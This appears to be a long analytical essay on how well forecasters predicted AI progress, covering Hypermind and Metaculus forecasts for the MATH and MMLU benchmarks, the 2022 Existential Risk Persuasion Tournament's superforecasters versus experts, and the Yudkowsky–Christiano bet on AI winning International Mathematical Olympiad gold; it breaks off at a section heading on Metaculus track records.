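Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, and the limit varied from question to question. In September 2021, before the results were known, Lifland asked readers to pay attention mostly to his medians, because he would have given all his forecasts much longer tails if he could. Such a limit can make an ordinary miss look nearly impossible, so the crowd's percentiles are less trustworthy than its point forecasts.

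To see how much the cap could explain, suppose the crowd's distributions had been normal curves centred on its point forecasts. For the MMLU result to fall just inside the 90% interval, the standard deviation would have had to be 6.3 points, which a forecaster might reasonably have chosen. For MATH, it would have had to be 22.9 points, which would have put about 40% of the probability below 6.9%, a score that AI systems had already reached. No sensible forecaster would have entered that curve, with or without a cap. To allow properly for a score of 50%, a forecaster needed a lopsided distribution, with most of the probability at low scores and a long tail above.

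Lifland said his MATH forecast was narrower than it had to be under Hypermind's limit. He would have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus permits, but he was 90% sure that the actual score would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he saw a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the score inside his 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd. He also found that his tails were too short on Metaculus, where he had more freedom, so Hypermind's limit was not the only reason for his overconfidence.

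The forecasters may also not have tried very hard. Each benchmark's $5,000, divided among 60 to 70 people, comes to roughly $80 each, or $20 per date. The near dates paid less. Hypermind set aside $3,000 of the tournament's $30,000 for 2022, and the tournament had six questions, four on benchmarks and two on computing power. If all six had equal shares, the MATH forecast for 2022 was worth less than $10 to the average forecaster. Lifland added that a fixed prize pool discourages people from sharing their reasoning, because helping a rival costs them money. Steinhardt conceded in a later comment that these forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions" or else hadn't tried hard enough.

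The Samotsvety forecast is the best answer to both complaints. Its members earned a high hourly rate and used Elicit, a tool that let them enter any distribution, but they were also surprised. This is only one forecast, and the group included Lifland, who had entered the contest, but it suggests that better pay and a better website would not have been enough to prevent the error on MATH.

The results also depend on the exact deadline. Had it fallen one day earlier, before Minerva's release, the crowd's forecasts would have been too low on two benchmarks and too high on two, with an average error of only −0.8 points. Those results would have shown no general tendency to underestimate AI.

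With an earlier deadline, the crowd would still have been wrong on the next question, because Minerva's score was also far above the 21% predicted for 2023. It was far above the 31% predicted for 2024 too, and nearly reached the 52% predicted for 2025. The timing of Minerva's release made the 2022 error much larger than it might have been, but it can't explain why the crowd expected a score of about 50% to take four years.

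### The forecasts for June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt urged ML researchers to register forecasts for the following year, and on 17 July 2022 he registered his own. For MATH, he gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. For MMLU, he gave an 18% chance of a score below 74% and a 25% chance of one above 89%. Metaculus had meanwhile opened matching questions. Its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* specifies that answers should resolve identically to Hypermind's, which makes the comparison between the crowds reasonably fair.

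| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH forecast (result 69.6%) | Error | MMLU forecast (result 86.4%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | −48.6 | 63.4% | −23.0 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | −5.5 | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | +3.4 | 82% | −4.4 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | +4.4 | about 82% | about −4 |

The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. Metaculus forecasters expected slightly more progress than he did, and he judged that they had done slightly better. The Hypermind crowd also did well on MATH, where the result fell within its fairly narrow range, but the MMLU result was far outside the crowd's predictions for the second year running.

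A common shock can't explain that last miss. The record came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so none of the groups knew its score in July 2022, but it was well within the range that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd thought likely. Hypermind's forecasters also had more time, since their question stayed open until 14 August. By then Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, and he had calculated that combining the two models' strengths would already give 74.2%.

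Hypermind's revisions suggest that its forecasters learned they had been wrong about MATH without concluding that they might be wrong about language models more generally. After Minerva, they raised their 2023 forecast for MATH by 43 points, from 21% to 64.1%. They raised their MMLU forecast by only 9 points, and nearly half of that was unavoidable because Chinchilla had already passed the old forecast.

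A person who had forecast on Hypermind offered more mundane reasons. He thought that its traders knew less about AI, and that showing the current scores on the site might have led uninformed forecasters to predict lower ones. He also asked whether the 2023 figures included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated. If they did, part of the second MMLU miss was the first one counted again. He had not forecast on the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before it was public.

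Whether the small errors on MATH were overestimates or underestimates depended on a contest rule. The OpenAI paper that reported the 69.6% also included a stronger method, which the rules excluded. If they had allowed it, Steinhardt's slight overestimate would have been an underestimate of about 7 points. Steinhardt was also responsible for settling ambiguous cases, an arrangement he had called "a bit sketchy".

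Metaculus forecasters could keep updating after July, which makes their last forecasts less informative. Their final median for MATH was 76.3%, which was too high, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. For MMLU, the final median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, only 0.2 points from the result. That precision is unremarkable if most people last updated after OpenAI had published GPT-4's score.

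The 2023 results also changed Steinhardt's mind about ML experts. A year earlier he had thought they would do worse than the forecasters, but his own formal predictions had since done rather well, and so had those of experts in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in that tournament gave the eventual MATH and MMLU scores more probability than superforecasters did. Steinhardt suspected that experts who register forecasts are more likely to be right than those who don't. He noted that his earlier impression had come from hallway conversations, in which nobody had tried to work out a careful number. He also pointed out that his own success rests on two questions.

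### The 2024 and 2025 targets

Steinhardt reviewed the first two dates in detail. A state-of-the-art score never falls, so for the other two dates, any earlier record sets a lower limit on the result and any later record sets an upper limit.

Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score before 1 January 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. If the two questions accepted the same results as valid, the MATH score must be between 69.6% and 94.8% for June 2024 and at least 94.8% for June 2025.

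LLM Stats' *MMLU*, a collection of published scores on the benchmark, lists 90.8% for OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and 91.8% for its successor o1, released that December. GPT-5 has the highest score on the list, 92.5%, but it came out in August 2025, after the last deadline.

| Target | Forecast | Predicted score | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2024 | Hypermind, 2021 | 31% | 69.6–94.8% | −38.6 to −63.8 |
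| MATH, June 2024 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 83% | 69.6–94.8% | +13.4 to −11.8 |
| MATH, June 2025 | Hypermind, 2021 | 52% | 94.8–100% | −42.8 to −48.0 |
| MATH, June 2025 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 88% | 94.8–100% | −6.8 to −12.0 |
| MMLU, June 2024 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 88% | 86.4–90.8% | +1.6 to −2.8 |
| MMLU, June 2025 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 93% | about 91.8% | about +1.2 |

The true figure for MATH in June 2024 is probably near the top of the wide range. The Metaculus median in later forecasts for that date was 91.1%. If that is right, the crowd's 2022 forecast was about 8 points too low and Hypermind's original one about 60 points too low. By 2025 there was little room left for improvement. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), which uses a 500-problem version of the benchmark, lists a best score of 96.4%, and the company no longer runs it on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

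The original Hypermind forecasts for MATH were far too low on all four dates. The four errors are related, because the same people made all the forecasts in the same few weeks, with the same view of how quickly language models would learn mathematics. The Metaculus forecasts from July 2022 were only somewhat too low on MATH for 2025 and were close on MMLU for both years, with a slight overestimate for 2025. Minerva came out between the two sets of forecasts, and most of the error on MATH disappeared once forecasters had seen it.

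Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, so the CIFAR-10 result, the one clear case in which the crowd expected too much, comes from a single year. Samotsvety's forecast for 2026 can also now be checked. The group gave a 75% chance that the best MATH score would be about 50% or lower, but the best score had reached 94.8% before the end of 2024.

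## Superforecasters and experts on the same questions in 2022

The 2021 contest collected no forecasts from superforecasters in the strict sense, and almost all its evidence on ML experts came from Steinhardt. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave superforecasters and experts the same benchmark questions under the same rules. Participants forecast the best scores in 2024 and 2030, and the 2024 results are now known.

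### How the tournament worked

Tetlock's research team recruited people in the spring of 2022, and 169 of them took part between June and October. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how active and accurate each person was.

That total was generous next to Hypermind's prizes, but it covered much more work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions, so the pay was roughly $34 to $170 a question, compared with the $80 or so per benchmark that Hypermind's contestants could expect. The institute counts 172 questions, probably because many of the 59 asked about several dates. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but even 60 hours would have left only about an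 hour for each question. One participant recalled needing 90 minutes for a first forecast on a single pandemic question.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and later had the two groups exchange arguments. Each team wrote a summary of its members' reasons. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. On questions that nobody can settle for decades, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. For the 2024 questions, they could wait for the results and pay prizes for accuracy.

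### Who counted as an expert

Published counts of the two groups differ. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count may well be right, because one reader who compared the results with Samotsvety's reported that 88 superforecasters contributed to a single AI-risk estimate.

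The difference hardly matters for AI, because far fewer people answered those questions. Hadshar's tables show 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine domain experts for the question on the arrival date of advanced AI, and 27 to 32 superforecasters and five domain experts for the question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that artificial general intelligence exists. The numbers for MATH and MMLU may differ somewhat, but an "expert" result on AI in this tournament could easily rest on fewer than ten people.

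"Domain experts" on an AI question should mean AI experts only. Hadshar distinguishes them from "all experts", who also include specialists in other fields and people who study threats to humanity in general. Other write-ups of the tournament are less strict. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, for example, uses "expert" for any of these people. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The recruitment notice had welcomed anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally".

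According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The experts who stayed were probably unusually interested in forecasting, existential risk or both. One participant believed that the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

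### Which results were real misses?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Three were about language-model benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on texts thousands of words long. The institute reports the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
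|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all three. But the institute doesn't define "the achieved outcomes" in its summary, and how far off the forecasts were depends on the definition. The probability of one exact score would be close to zero, so the figures must be probabilities of either a score at least as high as the result or a score within a range containing it.

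If the probabilities are for a score "at least this high", the actual results fell at the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts for MATH, the 93rd for MMLU and the 80th for QuALITY. For the experts, they fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th. All of these are within a central 90% interval. A well-calibrated forecaster would be as surprised as the superforecasters were on MATH about once in 11 questions, and as surprised as they were on MMLU about once in 14.

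If the figures instead refer to ranges ten points wide, 43.5% is excellent, 21% to 25% is respectable, and 7% to 9% is poor. For comparison, a forecaster whose distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 12 points can give any such range a probability of at most 32%. On either definition, the experts can't have been badly wrong about QuALITY, and only the superforecasters' figures for MATH and MMLU look like clear misses.

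The experts' MATH forecast may have been worse than it looks from the 21.4% figure. Steinhardt reported that the AI experts' final forecast for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. If the tournament's question resolved at 94.8%, as Barnett's Metaculus question did, the experts' median was 14.8 points too low and the result was just below their 95th percentile.

These figures could still be consistent if the institute averaged individual probabilities. If seven experts gave the outcome 5% and two gave it 80%, the average would be 21.7%, even though the typical expert would have been very surprised. In a group of nine, one expert moving from 80% to 10% would lower the average by almost eight points. The tournament's question may also have resolved at a lower score under stricter rules.

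The experts did better than the superforecasters, but not by enough to establish that they generally understand AI progress better. The same few models set records on all three tests, so the results are not independent. The evidence probably favours the experts' view of language models by a ratio much closer to the 2 or 3 to 1 that a single benchmark gives than to the roughly 17 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios in the table.

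Superforecasters gave the MMLU result even less probability than the MATH result. If they had doubted only that language models could handle long chains of reasoning, they would have been less wrong about MMLU than about MATH. This suggests that they had low expectations of language models in general, although the comparison is loose because one outcome may have covered a narrower range of scores than the other.

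### Before and after Minerva

Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022, while participants were making their first forecasts. They could revise these until 31 October. The tournament therefore recorded their expectations both when many had not heard of the result and after they had had months to consider it.

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%. Nobody who knew that Minerva had just scored 50.3% would sensibly give a 95% chance to a score below 55% two years later, so most of them must not have known. For someone who knew only the old record of about 7%, a range reaching 55% was fairly wide. Hypermind's crowd had predicted only 31% for 2024. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters', and Steinhardt suggested that the experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

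Google's announcement surprised some participants as it did other forecasters, since one participant had received the first instructions two weeks earlier, on 15 June. But the median first-stage forecast dates from July, so at least half of the forecasts came after the result was public, and those forecasters could have found it with a search. Steinhardt acknowledged that some had run out of time, but still thought the low forecasts showed poor intuitions about AI.

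The superforecasters then raised their forecasts considerably. Metaculus forecasts from August 2023 give bounds for their final 95th percentile, which Metaculus forecasters thought the 2024 score had a 25% chance of exceeding. It must have been above 69.6%, the record at the time, or that chance would have been 100%. It must also have been below the experts' figure of 95%, because the same forecasters gave the score only a 15% chance of exceeding that. A single published result therefore moved the top of the superforecasters' range by at least 14 points and perhaps by almost 40.

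Missing information therefore explains much of the initial gap between the groups, but not all of it. If the superforecasters had lacked only the news about Minerva, the two groups should have agreed once both had it, but the experts' final forecasts were still higher.

MMLU offers a rough control because both groups could have known the record from the start and no comparable jump came between the two stages. Chinchilla had set that record, 67.5%, in March, three months before the tournament began. Yet the superforecasters gave the eventual result less than a third of the probability that the experts did. By August 2023, after GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on Metaculus's version of the question, forecasters there gave the 2024 score a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance of exceeding the experts'.

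One missed announcement cannot explain that. The superforecasters may have wrongly assumed that progress in language models would soon slow, or they may have known less about the research in other ways, such as the effects of larger models and more data. The numbers alone don't show which.

Some of the superforecasters' revision may have come from discussion or from finally considering the question, rather than from learning about Minerva. Between the first and last forecasts, participants joined teams, read one another's arguments and had more time, and some left. There was no comparison group that remained unaware of Minerva.

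### Too optimistic about clean technology

The institute's results on climate technology are evidence that the superforecasters' low forecasts for AI did not reflect a general expectation that technology changes slowly.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
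| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in a year | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

Both groups expected hydrogen to be far cheaper than it was. On carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the result and the experts' was 60 times. Forecasters who distrusted technological change in general would not have made these errors. If the superforecasters' caution reflected a mistaken belief, that belief must have been more specific to AI, to software, or perhaps to fields where they had read few optimistic projections.

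The experts forecast more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The "domain experts" on each question were specialists in its subject, so the climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, and in AI that optimism happened to be closer to the truth. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, and the same bad luck could have affected both, such as the rise in interest rates that made new plants more expensive.

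These opposite errors partly cancelled out in the overall scores. In announcing the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute said the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

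Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

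Predicting no change in the best MATH score in October 2022 would have meant a forecast of 50.3%, which is 44.5 points below the best score at the end of 2024. The AI experts' median was 14.8 points below that final score. Extending the trend would have been useless on MATH, because nearly all the progress had come in a single day. It would have worked rather well on MMLU, where the record rose from 48.9% in September 2020 to 67.5% in March 2022, or about one point a month. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% in late 2024, about 8 points above the best model's actual score of 91.8%. Someone who forecast this way would have taken seriously the scores that superforecasters thought unlikely.

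### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The median domain expert in the tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on the risk from AI. Experts did better on the AI questions, but that doesn't show that their estimates of AI's dangers are more accurate. When the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, it found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

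This is a weak test of whether skill at forecasting AI goes with a particular view of AI risk, because most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI. Participants who were unusually good at predicting benchmarks might share a view of the risk that these figures don't show. People's views on risk also gave little indication of their short-run forecasts. The tournament's full report describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run questions between the people most and least worried about AI.

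A later project confirmed that short-run and long-run beliefs about AI are only loosely connected. The institute brought together 22 people, some who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and some who put it at 0.1%. Its research director described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). After 50 to 100 hours of work each, the two sides understood one another's arguments but had barely changed their estimates. The most informative short-run question was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Benchmark scores would presumably do less, so the MATH result doesn't show whether either group's long-run estimates are right.

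### How independent were the two groups?

The tournament encouraged participants to influence one another, so the superforecasters' and experts' errors may not be independent evidence. However, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. One superforecaster thought that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that it had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks.

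That failure concerns the large disagreements about existential risk. Shorter-run forecasts could move more, but they did not always become more accurate. Experts' forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run started much higher than superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while superforecasters' forecasts rose by less. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, which the institute acknowledged by mid-2023 was already too low, so the experts had moved towards the less accurate group.

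Shared reading probably influenced the forecasts more than argument did. The team summaries that Hadshar quotes repeatedly cite Metaculus forecasts and estimates by Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, both then at Open Philanthropy. One team suggested deferring to such sources where it had no strong argument against them. The organisers also gave everyone the same background documents. For the question on extinction from AI, these listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

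On MATH, at least one participant cited Steinhardt's blog during the later stages and took the Hypermind crowd's huge underestimate of progress in the 2021 contest as a warning not to repeat it. Some participants had therefore been told about this error, yet both groups' final forecasts for 2024 were still too low. The warning may have reduced their shared underestimate, whereas copying a low Metaculus forecast would have increased it.

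If common sources raised the correlation between the two groups' errors from 0.5 to 0.8, the effective number of forecasters would fall from 1.33 to 1.11, and the second group would add very little. Three benchmarks are far too few to estimate the actual correlation. The first-stage forecasts are the best for comparing the groups, because each participant made them alone. On MATH, superforecasters and experts differed more at that stage than in October, so part of their later agreement came from learning about the same Google model.

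## Olympiad gold, forecast by all three communities

The 2022 tournament had no team of rationalist-linked forecasters, so we can't tell from its benchmark results whether that community made the same errors as the others. The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a partial comparison, because tournament participants estimated when an AI would win gold, and two prominent figures in rationalist circles had made numerical forecasts of almost the same outcome a few months earlier. They were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 Olympiad. Christiano had also worked on language models at OpenAI, so he counts as an ML expert too.

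### What each group expected

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how abruptly AI would transform the world, and they wanted a near-term event on which their predictions differed. Christiano first said that Olympiad gold was well over five years away, and put the chance by the end of 2025 below 4%. He then looked through past contests and found that gold usually takes five complete solutions out of six, but that four are enough in some years. He also thought a good automatic theorem prover might solve many of the geometry problems and inequalities. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, settled on an 8% chance of an AI gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025. He put the chance of an AI solving a contest's hardest problem at 4%, and of a bronze or silver at perhaps 20%.

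Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky had spent little time on the number. After a reader pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave about 8%, he doubled their figure.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd (open-source AI only) | November 2021 | about 8% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% |
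| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% |
| Superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 2.3% |
| Domain experts | June to October 2022 | 8.6% |

All five thought that AI would probably not win gold by 2025, so they all erred in the same direction. The gold surprised both of the Forecasting Research Institute's groups more than the other three AI outcomes it scored. If the Institute's figures are the chances of gold by July 2025, the result fell at the 2.3rd percentile of the superforecasters' dates and the 8.6th percentile of the experts', so only the superforecasters' central 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile) excluded it.

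Nobody had surveyed ML researchers before the bet. One reader of Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. The tournament experts' 8.6% fits his guess better, although that figure may come from fewer than ten people.

A few forecasters were much less surprised. One reader of the post gave a 30% chance. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, someone opened a market on the bet, and an early trader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%. That early price is weak evidence of foresight, because few people were trading and they had little reason to tie up play money for years to correct an error.

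### Which questions were about the same event

Several popular questions had nearly identical titles but different rules. The rules for the bet appear in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where Christiano spelled them out in 2025:

- The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. For formal proofs, people could translate the problems, provided the translation gave no real help.
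- It had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, as human contestants do.
- Only complete solutions counted. A company could grade its own system if its verdict looked defensible.
- The company had to choose its system before the contest. It could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best one.

The system did not have to be open-source, meaning free for anyone to download and run. The IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for an AI to win gold, did require this, but Yudkowsky had left the condition out, treating it as a separate prediction about what companies would choose to publish. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* kept the condition, so its forecasters were predicting a harder and probably later event.

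Kalshi's real-money market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets to verify the outcome. XTX was offering its own prize for a gold-level AI and required the winner to share its model publicly.

| Question | What had to happen | Forecast in June or July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | Any AI reaches gold under contest time limits | 45% |
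| Manifold, 2025 contest only | Much the same, with no internet access | 45% |
| Metaculus, public model | A publicly available language model reaches gold | median 10 January 2026 |
| Metaculus, open-source | An open-source AI reaches gold | median 21 June 2026 |
| Metaculus, XTX prize | A team wins the main prize | 17% for 2025 |

The prize forecast and the two later dates come from Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) and its list of similar questions. Reading the 17% as the chance of an AI reaching gold that year would make forecasters seem far more doubtful than they were. Traders commenting under Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had the same confusion. One noticed that real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was near 70%, and another replied that the lower prices were probably about open-source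 systems.

Christiano's forecast also depended on timing. He thought he would have said 10% instead of 8% if companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He would have gone much higher if they had been allowed to attempt any past Olympiad at any time.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the July 2025 results, so its question can't have required an open-source system or an official medal. The superforecasters, the experts, Christiano and Yudkowsky were therefore all forecasting nearly the same event. The bet also covered the 2022 contest, held during the tournament, but hardly anyone expected an AI to win that year.

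### From Minerva to the silver medal

Only the open platforms recorded how opinion changed after 2022. In November 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2039. By early February 2022, when OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two Olympiad problems, the median was 26 December 2032, according to *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*. A second Metaculus forecast, which gave more weight to people with better forecasting records, was 3 April 2035. Skill on other questions does not seem to have helped much here.

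Minerva then scored 50.3% on MATH at the end of June. Wu (2022), who helped build the model, pointed out in *Minerva* that people had predicted such a score for 2025. Yet the Olympiad forecasts barely changed. A commenter on Steinhardt's review of the 2021 contest was surprised that the Metaculus date had moved so little. The tournament's superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts substantially after the news, but the institute reports that they gave Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance.

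They had a fair reason to treat MATH and the Olympiad differently. Part of Minerva's MATH score came from voting among many attempts, which works when only the final answer counts. An Olympiad solution is a proof of several pages, and two correct proofs may share hardly a sentence, so a simple vote does not work. A system could also do well on MATH with faulty reasoning, which would get little credit at the Olympiad.

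Rationalists remained divided. After GPT-4 came out, one LessWrong writer bet with Michael Vassar, a long-standing member of the community, and described the bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The writer chose terms similar to the Metaculus question but dropped the open-source condition.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. *AI achieves silver medal standard* notes that some problems took up to three days, so even a gold at that speed would not have settled the bet. Manifold's price still jumped by about 20 points after a news article that its publisher retracted, then by about 30 after the announcement, and soon stood at 69%. By October the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March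 2025 to October 2028.

The Metaculus median moved from 2039 to 2032 and then to 2026. Forecasters seem to have been slow to recognise a trend, although some of the movement may have come from newcomers, since 281 people had forecast on the question by October 2024.

### Was anyone still surprised in 2025?

Traders became less confident as the 2025 contest approached. Successive copies of Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* list the prices of the two related markets.

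| Date in 2025 | Gold by the end of 2025 | Gold at the 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| April | 80% | 68% |
| Late May | 69% | 52% |
| June | 58% | 45% |
| 12 July | 45% | – |

AI systems had not missed a chance to win during these months, so the passage of time alone can't explain the fall. Some traders pointed out that leading language models had scored below 5% that spring on the USAMO, a proof-based contest that helps select the American team. A newer Google model soon reached about 25%, but a sceptic replied that the problems were already public by then. Manifold traders also argued that the best systems for writing proofs were formal provers such as the one behind DeepMind's silver, and that ordinary language models had learned shortcuts that work only when nobody checks the reasoning. Christiano's detailed rules excluded late attempts, which probably also lowered the price of the longer-dated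 market.

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Each company's model solved five of the six problems. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose language model, which worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls both medals unofficial, but the bet did not require official ones. The price on Manifold rose to 93%, and the market resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed the outcome.

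People who had followed the silver result gave AI roughly even odds of winning gold a year later. The method was more surprising than the result. Christiano had thought AI was most likely to win gold with a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low gold threshold, and that a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard combinatorics problems. Shortly before the contest, he judged that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

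The choice of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes five of the problems as easy to medium and the sixth as "brutal", harder than almost anything set since 2000. Both models failed on the sixth, so the event to which Christiano had given 4% did not happen that year. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the minimum for gold. If another hard problem had replaced a medium one, the superforecasters might have looked cautious but sensible for another year. HVG's *100%-os eredményt ért el két AI a Nemzetközi Matematikai Diákolimpián* (2026) reports that AI models got full marks for the first time at the next Olympiad.

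Forecasters could have anticipated an uneven set of problems. In early 2022, a jury member from another mathematics contest told Christiano that he had underestimated how much easier it was to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. The jury member argued that a specialised AI might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems without being able to solve the sixth. Christiano agreed that 2015 would have been a good year for a machine but thought that most years would not be.

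It is harder to tell whether the three communities converged, because the tournament's participants recorded no later forecasts on this question, and Yudkowsky and Christiano kept their original numbers for the bet. Forecasts from the mixed crowds on Manifold and Metaculus did become much more accurate between 2022 and 2025.

### How much credit does a 16% forecast earn?

Yudkowsky won the bet, although he too had thought that gold by 2025 was unlikely. We can measure how strongly the result favours one forecaster over another by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened:

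16% / 2.3% ≈ 7

This is called a likelihood ratio. If someone had thought beforehand that the superforecasters were four times as likely as Yudkowsky to have the better view of the question, the gold medals would shift the odds to 7 to 4 in Yudkowsky's favour, a probability of about 64%. The ratio is 1.9 against the tournament's experts and exactly 2 against Christiano, who had promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which means a factor of two.

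If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 97.7% / 84%, or 1.16 in the superforecasters' favour. A forecaster who gives the higher probability to an unlikely event gains much more if it happens than they lose if it doesn't. It would take about 13 independent questions with the same two forecasts, all resolving "no", to cancel the seven-to-one advantage from this one.

Events given a 16% chance should happen about one time in six, so this outcome is consistent with good calibration. It is harder to reconcile with a forecast of 2.3%, but it doesn't rule out that this forecast was well calibrated. Someone who correctly gave 2.3% to each of twenty unrelated events would still have a 37% chance of seeing at least one happen.

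Yudkowsky and Christiano chose the question by looking for something they disagreed about, and Christiano later said that Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he disagreed with most. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too would risk a large loss, but found none that would be settled in time.

The ratio of seven compares two numbers and is much weaker evidence about the theories behind them. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. One reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's would be far too strong, because neither had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a change of about 5%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

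## Track records across many Metaculus questions

The MATH score and the Olympiad gold became well known partly because they surprised people, so we also need to look at less famous questions to find out whether forecasters habitually expect too little from AI. Metaculus has public forecasts on hundreds of AI questions, and several people checked them for errors between 2021 and 2023. One found weak signs that the crowd expected too much progress. Another found no overall bias, but found that the crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks. Their results differ largely because they counted different kinds of questions.

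### How to test many forecasts at once

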